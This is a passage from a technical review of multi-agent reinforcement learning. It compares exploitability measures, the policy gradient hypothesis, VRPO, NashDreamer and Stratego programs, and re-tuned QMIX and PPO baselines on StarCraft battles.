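These shares are high, but all four policies are very weak, and the A2C policies are more exploitable than random play. The test does not show how large the share would be for a policy with a NashConv of 0.1, whose few weaknesses are presumably harder for an opponent to find.

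The gaps were much larger in a test on a simplified hold'em game with about $4 \times 10^{13}$ information states. The policies were simple enough for Timbers and colleagues to work out their exact NashConv by hand. They compared their trained opponent with local best response, the poker-specific search that the ARMAC team also used. All figures are in big blinds per game.

| Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Trained opponent | Local best response |
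|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Against the trained opponent, always calling looks almost as safe as always folding, but always calling is about 55% more exploitable. Local best response gets that case right but misses a third of the exploitability of random play. Each method found between 65% and 100% of the true exploitability, and errors of that size can reverse the order of any two policies whose true values differ by less than a factor of about 1.5. Both methods give lower bounds, so the higher figure is always closer to the true value. Taking the higher figure in each row gives all three values to within about 1%, which is a reason to run several kinds of opponent.

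A weak opponent always makes the policy look safer than it is. The less effort a team puts into the opponents that attack its new method, the better the method looks. Fixing the budget in advance helps. For each frozen policy, *NashDreamer* trains ten PPO opponents per seat for 3,000 gradient steps, plays 100,000 games with each, and keeps the highest winnings. It rightly describes the result as a lower bound that readers can compare only with results from the same budget. Even with equal budgets, one method's weaknesses may take longer to find than another's.

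Exact calculation now makes it possible to check approximate measures in games of a realistic size. A team could train opponents against frozen policies in abrupt dark hex and compare the exploitability they find with the exact value. Rudolph and colleagues were well placed to make this comparison, but they give only approximate figures for the policies they used to check their version of MMD.

An exact exploitability figure also doesn't show how hard it is to learn to beat a program. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, which would distinguish the two programs.

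### Playing policies against each other

The simplest test of two programs is to let them play each other, but in games with hidden information the winner may be easier to exploit than the loser. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats a mixture of half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, but it has an exploitability of 1, compared with 0.25 for the mixture. Results can also be non-transitive (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so a ranking depends on which opponents take part. Rudolph and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on a common set of opponents, so results cannot be compared directly across papers.

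Head-to-head play can also understate a weakness. Timbers and colleagues played their A2C policy in Leduc against a near-equilibrium policy from 1,000 iterations of CFR+. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 chips per game, while a best response would have won about 2.4. The near-equilibrium policy won less because it gains from its opponent's mistakes but isn't tailored to exploit them.

The two measures often agree. In the five large games, Rudolph and colleagues found similar patterns in both. They used the same sequence form to calculate head-to-head results exactly, so their comparison has no sampling noise. In larger games the noise can be considerable. Fan and Farina's poker agent played a million hands against Slumbot, a well-known poker program, and won 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with an uncertainty of 19 thousandths. *NashDreamer* found no difference in head-to-head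 win rates in 13-card Goofspiel, although its estimates of NashConv differed by a factor of two or more. It considers those estimates more reliable than the win rates.

The policy used in matches may differ from the one that came out of training. Fan and Farina computed exploitability for their policies unchanged, but in the games against Slumbot they lowered the *temperature* to 0.1, which raises the odds between any two actions to the tenth power. Odds of 2 to 1 in the trained policy become 1,024 to 1 in the matches. They did this to remove leftover exploration, which is a sensible way to win more chips, but it also makes play much more predictable, and a perfect opponent might exploit that. Reproducing the match result requires the temperature as well as the trained weights.

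### A fighting game where the measures disagree

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, July 2026) compared head-to-head results with approximate exploitability in a simple two-player fighting game. Each character can move, block, and use quick or special attacks, and a special attack that lands wins the round. Moves take effect after a short delay, so players have to guess what the opponent will do.

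McDonald and colleagues trained four methods for 25 million steps, with five seeds each. Two were versions of PPO, one with a fixed entropy coefficient and one that lowered it to zero during training. The third was EMAgnet, the method of Maidment and colleagues, which pulls PPO towards a running average of its own past weights. The fourth was prioritised fictitious self-play, which plays a fifth of its games against saved copies of itself and picks the copies it loses to more often. To estimate exploitability, McDonald and colleagues froze each final policy and trained three PPO opponents against it.

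EMAgnet beat both PPO versions head to head, so a team that looked only at win rates would have ranked it above PPO. But the trained opponents exploited EMAgnet most consistently, as it lost the most games to them and drew the fewest. This is only weak evidence for ranking it below PPO, because its results against trained opponents did not differ significantly from those of either PPO version. The only statistically significant differences were between EMAgnet and prioritised fictitious self-play, with corrected p-values just under 0.05.

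Win rates against fixed opponents were even less informative. All four methods won roughly 85–95% of games against a player that acts at random. As the methods improved, they won less often against a player that stands still, because they learned to wait for the opponent to move first.

The exploitability estimates also depend on how well the trained opponents find weaknesses. One special attack requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps and then release it with a direction, which random play does about 0.001% of the time. Agents from all four methods rarely used it. The trained opponents used the same PPO settings as one of the four methods, so they probably missed it too, in which case the estimates would not include any weakness against that attack.

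EMAgnet's poor result is surprising because it had done well in small games. Maidment and colleagues measured exact exploitability in nine game variants, and the averaged network was the least exploitable policy in eight and did about as well as the baselines in the ninth. Bias against the method is unlikely, since McDonald, Tsang and Kerr all co-wrote the EMAgnet paper. The larger game or the tuning may explain the difference. Each method had its own hyperparameter sweep in the small games, whereas McDonald and colleagues describe their settings as only "naïvely tuned" by trial and error and make no firm claim about which method is better.

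One setting looks particularly doubtful. After each PPO update, the running average moves 0.01% of the way towards the current weights. The whole run has about 8,100 batches of 3,072 steps. If the average moves once per batch, the random starting weights still make up about 44% of it at the end of training, so the policy is pulled towards a partly random network throughout the run. If it moves at every gradient step, the starting weights disappear early on. The description of the method fits either reading, so someone reproducing the result would have to check the code.

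## Do specialised algorithms still win when the baselines are tuned?

Papers on games with hidden information have mostly used PPO as a baseline that loses to the new algorithm. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO was stronger than these comparisons suggested, and they wrote their exploitability software to test this.

### The policy gradient hypothesis

The policy gradient hypothesis concerns two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues propose that "appropriately tuned" policy gradient methods in the spirit of MMD are "competitive with or superior to" the specialised model-free deep learning algorithms that grew out of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR.

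In every update, MMD, PPO and PPG move the policy toward higher expected payoff, keep it partly random, and limit the size of the step. MMD has one term for each of these. PPO and PPG use an entropy bonus to maintain randomness and clipping or similar limits to control the step size.

The claim covers only model-free methods, which excludes programs that need access to the game tree, such as Deep CFR and the poker programs that combine CFR with search. R-NaD is also outside the three named families, because Rudolph and colleagues class it as a nonstandard policy gradient method. A win for PPO over R-NaD is therefore interesting, but it is not evidence about fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. The hypothesis also does not specify a training budget or a margin for "competitive".

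The words "appropriately tuned" make the claim hard to refute, since a PPO that loses may just need more tuning. A convincing counterexample would be a specialised method that stays ahead after further hyperparameter search has stopped improving PPO.

The argument has four premises:

1. MMD does well in these games, and PPO and PPG work in much the same way, so they should do well too.
2. PPO lost in earlier papers because researchers tuned it badly.
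3. When every algorithm gets the same sweep, PPO, PPG and MMD do at least as well as NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD.
4. The games and algorithms in the sweep are representative of the field.

The conclusion depends on the sweep result and how representative it is. The resemblance to MMD and the poor tuning explain why the earlier literature reached the opposite conclusion. The hypothesis could still be true even if PPO had lost for some other reason.

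### What the 7,000 runs found

Rudolph and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately in each of the five games, then re-ran the best five configurations on new seeds. For the head-to-head matches, they chose entrants by exploitability and added a near-equilibrium policy computed with discounted CFR.

| Algorithm | Exploitability | Head to head |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | lowest overall, roughly equal to one another | matched or beat the other learning algorithms, roughly equal to one another |
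| R-NaD | close to the generic methods or level with them in some cases, usually worse | close to them or worse |
| NFSP | close to the generic methods or level with them in some cases, usually worse | not competitive |
| PSRO | poor in abrupt dark hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, occasional success in dark hex | not competitive |
| ESCHER | not competitive in any game | not competitive |

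The two measures agree, but the matches are not an independent check because the entrants came from the same training runs and were selected for low exploitability.

Rudolph and colleagues plot most of these results but give figures for the PSRO sweep. In abrupt dark hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, the best quarter of PSRO configurations reached an exploitability of about 0.89 or lower, and the median was between 0.99 and 1. In a game without draws, an exploitability of 0.89 means that a best response wins about 94% of its games. In later work by Fan and Farina, PPO and similar methods reach roughly 0.10 to 0.12, which means a best response wins 55% or 56%.

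PSRO sometimes succeeds in ordinary 3×3 dark hex because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The Q-learner that trains PSRO's responses produces policies that always pick the action with the highest estimated value. Such policies are easy to beat in most hidden-information games, so PSRO has to mix many of them, but in 3×3 dark hex one good response is enough. The game also involves no chance, so a deterministic first player either beats every opponent or loses every game to a best response. Its exploitability is therefore 0 or 1, which fits the report that some PSRO configurations found an exact equilibrium on some seeds and missed it on others.

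The hypothesis only requires the generic methods to be competitive, so it is consistent with NFSP and R-NaD losing narrowly. Their narrow losses are evidence against the stronger claim that specialised methods are obsolete, especially since both algorithms started from settings meant for other games.

### Did earlier papers tune PPO badly?

Rudolph and colleagues give three reasons, beyond the usual ones, why PPO baselines may be weak in these games. Researchers who expect PPO to fail may stop tuning once it does. Many papers judge PPO by head-to-head results, which can be non-transitive, so a search that follows win rates can cycle without improving. The entropy coefficients that work best in their sweep are also at least five times higher than common library defaults.

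A rival explanation is that MMD works because it limits each update differently from PPO. It uses the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the new policy often plays an action that the old one rarely played. Most other methods use clipping or the forward divergence, which is large when the new policy drops an action that the old one often played. If a policy moves from 99% heads to 50% heads, the reverse divergence is 1.61 and the forward one is 0.64. For the opposite move, from 50% to 99%, the two figures swap. MMD therefore resists bringing back rare actions more strongly than methods that use the forward divergence, and resists dropping common actions less strongly.

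Rudolph and colleagues doubt that this matters much with neural networks. The near-tie between PPO and MMD is only weak evidence for their view, because their MMD is a slightly modified PPO that keeps PPO's clipping. The experiment doesn't show how a method with only the reverse KL penalty would perform.

The tuning explanation is easier to check, and Fan and Farina provide some numbers. They trained ordinary self-play PPO, which they call IPPO (independent PPO), with four strengths of pull toward uniform play, which has the same effect as an entropy bonus. In three of the five games, lowering the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.02 raised exploitability:

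| Game | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.02 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.110 | 0.141 | 28% |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.105 | 0.148 | 41% |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.102 | 0.173 | 70% |

A difference of this size can easily reverse the order of two close methods, but the weaker PPO is still far ahead of the PSRO runs above. A low coefficient could explain PPO's poor results in earlier papers only if performance drops quickly between 0.02 and the library defaults of 0.01 or 0, or if other settings were also wrong. Re-running a few of the old baselines with only the coefficient changed would settle this with little compute.

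### Was the sweep fair to the specialised methods?

Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm the same network and optimiser and varied only numerical settings. They kept categorical settings fixed, such as the rule PSRO uses to mix its policies, and they concede that good configurations may differ in these choices.

PSRO can use any learner to train its responses, but the sweep paired it with a Q-learner, which weakens the comparison. Since PPO does well in these games through self-play, a natural test would be PSRO with PPO as the learner. If that version still lost, the double-oracle procedure would be the likely cause.

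But the restrictions also applied to the generic methods. Fan and Farina later got lower exploitability from PPO, PPG and MMD with a different network and optimiser and longer training, so the 2025 comparison did not measure those methods at their best either. Nobody knows which group of methods would gain more from a wider search.

The limit of 10 million steps probably disadvantages some methods more than others. Fictitious play and double oracle may gain the most from a longer run, because they have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for every new response.

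For fictitious play, though, a moderately longer run would not be enough. Even with exact best responses, Rudolph and colleagues' tabular version was still at 0.193 in abrupt dark hex and 0.287 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe after 512 iterations. Fan and Farina's PPO reached 0.110 and 0.105 with a neural network. If the error of fictitious play shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations, it needs about

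$$512 \times \left(\frac{0.193}{0.110}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}600 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 512 \times \left(\frac{0.287}{0.105}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}800$$

iterations to catch up. Spreading 10 million steps over 3,800 responses leaves about 2,600 steps for each, or a few hundred games. NFSP avoids separate training runs by updating its response and its average continuously, which may be why it came closer than PSRO.

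The same reasoning does not explain ESCHER's poor results, because tabular CFR converges much faster than fictitious play. The problem must come from ESCHER's sampled regrets, its networks or its settings, and a better neural version of CFR might not share it. The neural versions of discounted CFR that Xu and colleagues tested in small games would be obvious candidates for testing in the five large games.

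Rudolph and colleagues predicted that the specialised algorithms would lose and say that readers should scrutinise their tuning for that reason. Among them, Samuel Sokota and Zico Kolter co-wrote the MMD paper, and Eugene Vinitsky and Alexandre Bayen co-wrote an earlier paper on PPO's success in cooperative games. Gabriele Farina, also on the team, co-wrote the paper on ESCHER, one of the specialised algorithms. The team had more to gain from a win for policy gradients, but it fixed the selection rule in advance, documented the source of each default and published every run, including the failures. These precautions make hidden favouritism in the tuning unlikely, but they can't correct for choices made before the sweep, such as the favourable starting value for the entropy coefficient.

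### Five games and three families

In the four board games, the only hidden information is the opponent's moves. Liar's Dice is the only game that involves chance, and none of the five has poker's wide range of payoffs. Rudolph and colleagues could also only use games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They acknowledge that four of the games are similar and do not expect the ranking to hold in every game, and they note that it varies even across these five.

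Poker is the most important omission. Fan and Farina, who favour policy gradients, still describe CFR as a leading approach for no-limit hold'em. They consider it less suited to games such as Stratego, where the amount of private information makes the game tree hard to expand. The CFR family might therefore perform better on a sample with several poker variants than on one made up mostly of small board games.

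The choice of algorithms is even narrower. Rudolph and colleagues cite six deep learning methods based on fictitious play, twelve based on double oracle and three based on CFR in their literature review, but they tested only one from each group. They used the original deep learning methods for fictitious play and double oracle, from 2016 and 2017, and the most recent of the three CFR methods. Any of the other 18 may contain an improvement that matters in large games. One of them is AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

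They reply that it is not clear whether the later variants have fixed the slow convergence of the originals. That is fair, because most of the papers on those variants report exact exploitability only in games the size of Leduc, where a method's weaknesses at scale would not show. At least one result suggests that ideas from fictitious play still have value. In McDonald and colleagues' fighting game, prioritised fictitious self-play was significantly harder to exploit than EMAgnet, a modified PPO.

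Rudolph and colleagues write that their results "unambiguously support" the hypothesis, but that they do not claim to have established it. Both statements are reasonable. The original NFSP, the original PSRO and ESCHER did not beat generic methods in these games at this budget, and only a serious flaw in the sweep would change that result. Extending it to "methods based on" the three families is a prediction about some 18 algorithms that were not in the experiment.

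### VRPO and the longer training run

Most follow-up work has improved policy gradient methods instead of defending the specialised algorithms. Fan and Farina's VRPO (variance-reduced policy optimization), introduced in May 2026, changes how PPO estimates an action's advantage.

PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the surprises that follow a move. With a critic $V$ that estimates the value of each state, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the estimate for the move at time $t$ is

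$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big[\, r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k}) \,\big].$$

The trouble is that later moves are random. In most single-agent tasks the randomness fades as the policy settles down, but in a hidden-information game the equilibrium itself is random, so the noise never goes away. VRPO uses a critic $Q$ that values each action, and subtracts the value of the action that the player actually took:

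$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big[\, r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - Q(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\big].$$

Matching pennies shows the difference. The first player chooses heads, and the second, without seeing the choice, plays heads or tails with equal probability. The first player's true advantage for heads is 0, since both choices win half the time. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a perfect critic, GAE gives +1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't, so its estimates are correct on average but each is off by 1. VRPO subtracts the known value of the second player's move, which is the same +1 or −1, so its estimate is exactly 0.

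Fan and Farina prove that VRPO's new estimate has a smaller expected squared error than GAE, even when GAE has a perfect critic, if later actions differ in value and VRPO's own critic is accurate enough. In matching pennies, VRPO's critic is accurate enough if its errors are below a quarter of a point. During training, this critic takes both players' hidden information as input, while the policy takes only its own player's.

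Fan and Farina compared VRPO with IPPO, MMD, PPG and MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic also sees all the hidden information. They report that VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every baseline in three of the five games, and that their tuned baselines beat the 2025 figures. The second claim does not compare like with like:

| | Rudolph and colleagues | Fan and Farina |
|---|---|---|
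| Length of a run | 10 million moves | 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games, or 4.1 million games |
| Network | three fully connected layers of 512 units | small transformer followed by fully connected layers |
| Optimiser | Adam | Muon |
| Entropy coefficient | constant | shrinks after iteration 500 |
| Published tuning | 50 random configurations, all swept settings at once | four values each for three settings, one setting at a time |

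A game of abrupt dark hex or abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so 4.1 million games contain at least 20 million moves, and the newer baselines trained at least twice as long in these two games. The comparison is less certain for Liar's Dice, which can end after two moves. Since every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps in 2025, longer training alone may explain why the newer baselines did better.

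The size of VRPO's lead also depends on tuning. The table shows exploitability, averaged over seeds, at two values of the coefficient that pulls the policy toward uniform play.

| Game | Coefficient | VRPO | MAPPO | IPPO | MMD | PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
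| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.121 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.111 |

VRPO beats every baseline in all three games when the coefficient is 0.1, the default in Fan and Farina's training recipe, but loses to at least one baseline in each game when it is 0.05. When each method uses its own best coefficient, VRPO leads the best baseline by 9% in abrupt dark hex, 14% in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and 3% in Liar's Dice. The 9% and 3% leads are within the noise.

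Fan and Farina also swept $\lambda$ and the clipping range. If we compare each side's lowest figure from all three sweeps, VRPO leads by 26%, 15% and 18%. But the $\lambda$ and clipping sweeps apparently kept the default coefficient of 0.1, which suits VRPO better than the baselines, so the baselines were never run with both their best coefficient and better values of $\lambda$ or the clipping range. VRPO is probably the better method, but the size of its lead will be unclear until someone tunes all the settings together.

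The game parameters listed for the Liar's Dice experiment need checking before anyone tries to reproduce it. With two five-sided dice per player, there are 20 legal opening bids, but the list gives a maximum of 11 available actions and 13 steps. Those numbers fit a game with one five-sided die per player, which has ten bids, one call and two rolls. They may be left over from a smaller test version, since the reported number of information states matches the game with two dice each.

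For the policy gradient hypothesis, the most useful result in this work is that the baselines IPPO, MMD and PPG, at their best coefficients, finish within 15% of one another in each game. Rudolph and colleagues found similarly close results with a different network and optimiser, though the two studies share an author, Farina. The VRPO results don't test the hypothesis, because Fan and Farina didn't run any method based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in these games.

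### R-NaD against MMD in *NashDreamer*

*NashDreamer*, a September 2026 paper from outside this group, is by Tomáš Holeček and Viliam Lisý, who also co-wrote the 2021 OpenSpiel replication. They train a *world model*, a network that learns to simulate the game, and let a policy learn from both simulated and real games. They tried R-NaD and MMD as the learning method, each with and without the world model, so the study also compares the two methods.

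The table gives their estimates of NashConv in the two games too large for exact calculation (lower is better):

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards: after 10,000 batches | 20,000 | 30,000 | Battleship, 5×5: after 10,000 batches | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| MMD with world model | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
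| R-NaD with world model | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.17 |

Plain R-NaD's lead over plain MMD in Goofspiel is the clearest case in the recent literature of a more game-theoretic method beating a generic one in a large game, but tuning could explain it. MMD used one fixed configuration, taken from the generic settings of Rudolph and colleagues, and *NashDreamer* acknowledges that tuning for each game would probably improve MMD's results. R-NaD's results also vary widely between seeds. The two-standard-deviation range around its final score is 0.07 to 0.65, just below MMD's range of 0.66 to 0.81.

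In Goofspiel, MMD hardly improved over the last 10,000 batches. Its pull toward uniform play had a constant coefficient of 0.2, and a constant pull stops MMD short of equilibrium. This suggests changing the coefficient first, since shrinking it during training would make MMD a fairer opponent for R-NaD. In Battleship, MMD was still improving at the end and stayed slightly ahead.

The world model mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. *NashDreamer* measured exact exploitability in phantom tic-tac-toe with ten seeds, and R-NaD with the world model reached plain R-NaD's final exploitability after about a quarter as many real games. In Leduc, the default world model made R-NaD worse because the model failed to learn how the private cards are dealt. R-NaD is a regularised policy gradient method, so none of these results covers fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

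### Ataraxos and DeepNash in Stratego

Stratego is far too large for exact exploitability to be computed, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. DeepNash, the R-NaD program from 2022, was the strongest published Stratego program until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Four of that paper's six authors had also worked on the 2025 comparison of policy gradient methods.

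Ataraxos learns by self-play with a policy gradient method close to PPO and MMD. It controls its updates with PPO's clipping, a reverse KL penalty, a limit on gradient size and a shrinking learning rate, and it adds a regularisation term that keeps play random. The main idea is to start training with strong regularisation and large updates, then shrink both together. Sokota and colleagues found that shrinking the regularisation too slowly left the program weak. Shrinking it too fast brought quick gains, but the program then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

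Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, the program plays out each candidate move from many such predictions, and one extra MMD update adjusts the policy for the current move. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. Most of its strength therefore comes from self-play training.

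Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win and draw over three weeks of play. The match therefore roughly tested whether a strong, motivated human could exploit the program, though 20 games gave him few chances to find a weakness. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, the policy network without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, with 29 wins to 17, 36 to 12 and 26 to 21.

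The comparison with DeepNash is lopsided in cost as well as in results:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

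DeepNash also lost to Niemeijer at the 2023 championship. The difference is too large to put down to luck, but it can't be attributed to the learning algorithm alone. Ataraxos also has a custom GPU simulator, a different network design, and a filter that trains only on moves with a large estimated advantage. In tests by Sokota and colleagues, removing any one of the filter, the shrinking learning rate or the shrinking regularisation made a material difference. R-NaD with the same simulator, filter and schedules might have closed much of the gap. Ataraxos shows that a well-tuned policy gradient method can reach superhuman play in a very large hidden-information game, and how much tuning that took.

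Sokota and colleagues applied the same approach to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players. Without search, their network beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per game, and an older program, DouZero, by 0.286. Fan and Farina report the same two scores and margins of error for VRPO. Zhiyuan Fan is an author of both papers, so the results probably come from the same network and should be counted once.

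They also asked DeepMind for a direct match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, and offered to build whatever it required. DeepMind replied that this was impossible because DeepNash's code no longer works. Nobody can therefore re-run the best-known result for R-NaD, and a controlled comparison in Stratego would have to start with a new implementation. The code for Ataraxos is public, so the new implementation could at least use the same simulator.

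## Cooperative video games: re-tuned baselines and reporting standards

Researchers in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning argued about weak baselines several years before anyone proposed the policy gradient hypothesis. In 2020 and 2021, several groups re-tuned older methods in cooperative games and found that these performed about as well as newer methods that had supposedly surpassed them. Performance is easier to measure in these games because the agents share one reward and face a fixed computer opponent or none, so researchers can use a win rate or score instead of computing a best response.

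### StarCraft battles and Hanabi

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each of the 2 to 27 units on a team is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Its 23 maps are rated easy, hard or super hard. Their names often list the armies, so in 5m vs 6m, five marines fight six. Most papers estimate a win rate from 32 test games, so a reported 96.9% means 31 wins. At a true win rate of 50%, the standard error of such an estimate is about 9 percentage points.

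Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players give each other a limited number of hints and try to stack cards in ascending order. A perfect score is 25.

Most algorithms for these games use centralised training with decentralised execution. A network may use the full game state during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations during play.

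### QMIX and its mixing rule

A team that shares one reward has trouble working out which agent earned it. Value decomposition handles this by giving each agent its own estimate of how good its actions are and combining the estimates into one value for the team, which training then fits to the shared reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the estimates up. QMIX, from 2018, combines them with a small neural network $g$ that also sees the full state $s$:

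$$Q_{tot} = g(s, Q_1, \dots, Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The monotonicity constraint on the right means that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. The agents can therefore maximise the team's value by each picking their own best action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VDN's sum also satisfies the constraint, and that QMIX allows more general combinations of the agents' values.

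QMIX's monotonicity constraint prevents it from representing the payoffs of some games. Suppose two agents each have three actions. They earn 12 if both choose the first action, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 otherwise. The first action is better than the second when the partner also picks the first, and worse when the partner doesn't. A monotonic combination has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does, so it can't represent these payoffs, and QMIX may learn a policy that earns 0.

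Several later algorithms, including QPLEX, WQMIX and LICA, loosen or remove QMIX's monotonicity constraint, and the papers introducing them reported better results than QMIX on SMAC.

### What tuning did for QMIX

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that those improvements came with other changes to the code. The published rankings were also inconsistent, with QPLEX beating QMIX in one paper and losing to it in another.

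Hu and colleagues changed QMIX's settings one at a time, with five training runs per experiment and 10 million game steps per run. They found that these settings mattered most:

- **Optimiser.** They replaced RMSProp with Adam, which averages recent gradients and so makes faster progress when many parallel games supply fresh data. They report that the win rate on the super hard map corridor rose by 100%, which must mean percentage points, because default QMIX never won there.
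- **Learning target.** QMIX normally learns from one real reward plus the network's own estimate of everything after it, and that estimate is poor early in training. A method called Peng's $Q(\lambda)$ mixes in longer stretches of real rewards, giving a stretch of $n$ steps the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The average stretch is then $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, or 2.5 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and 10 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Longer stretches contain more random moves, and at 0.9 the extra noise hurt learning.
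- **Replay memory.** A memory of 5,000 past games gave steadier learning than one of 20,000. Teammates keep changing their behaviour, so old games soon become misleading.
- **Exploration.** Each agent starts with random moves and gradually makes fewer of them. Stretching this phase from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38% on 6h vs 8z and by 23% on 3s5z vs 3s6z, two super hard maps. At a million steps, learning collapsed.
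- **Network width.** Going from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate on 3s5z vs 3s6z by 18%.

The number of games played in parallel also affects results. If a game lasts 100 steps and QMIX updates its network after each round of games, it makes 100,000 updates in 10 million steps with one game at a time but only 12,500 with eight. Fewer parallel games gave better results for the same number of steps, but training took longer and was less stable.

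The table shows QMIX's median win rates with default settings, with one set of tuned settings shared across all maps (except for a longer exploration phase on 6h vs 8z), and with settings tuned separately for each map.

| Map | Default | One tuned configuration | Tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m (hard) | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| MMM2 (super hard) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 27m vs 30m (super hard) | 56% | 100% | 100% |
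| 3s5z vs 3s6z (super hard) | 3% | 75% | 93% |
| corridor (super hard) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h vs 8z (super hard) | 0% | 84% | 93% |

The last column shows the best median reached during training. Taking the peak slightly favours QMIX, but luck can't explain the difference between 0% and 93%.

Hu and colleagues then compared QMIX with its successors under similar conditions. They searched for one general configuration per algorithm on two maps and tested it on nine hard and super hard maps. On average, QMIX won 94% of games, Qatten 93%, QPLEX 92%, and VDN and WQMIX 90% each. It is safer to read these results as showing that the five methods are about equal, although Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its variants. Almost all of QMIX's lead over VDN and Qatten comes from 3s5z vs 3s6z, where QMIX won 75%, Qatten 62% and VDN 43%. That map was one of the two used for tuning, and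 WQMIX and VDN ran with QMIX's settings.

The result for LICA is harder to accept. LICA won few games in this comparison, but Hu and colleagues had cut its critic network from about 29.7 million weights to 389,000 to bring it closer in size to the others. They also trained it for 10 million steps, while the original LICA experiments used 64 million. The comparison shows that LICA does badly with a small network and a short run, which doesn't contradict its published results.

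Hu and colleagues built an algorithm, RIIT, to test the constraint more directly. RIIT doesn't need monotonicity to choose actions, so they could remove the constraint and leave everything else the same. Performance dropped when they did. They argue that SMAC's rewards, mostly for damage dealt and enemies killed, divide naturally among the agents, so the constraint excludes only combinations that the game doesn't need. The successors could still be better in games like the one with the 12-point payoff.

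### PPO with separate critics and with a shared one

PPO, the method at the centre of the policy gradient hypothesis, also had a poor reputation in cooperative games because researchers thought it needed too many games compared with methods that learn from a replay memory. The two main versions are independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic uses global information during training.

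Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, ran IPPO on 16 SMAC maps with mild tuning for individual maps. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on corridor, 6h vs 8z and 3s5z vs 3s6z, the three maps where default QMIX almost never wins. Hu and colleagues later raised QMIX's win rate on these maps to between 93% and 100%.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested why IPPO works. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for it, so clipping does more than slow learning down. They suggest that it prevents sudden changes in one agent that would upset what its teammates have learned.

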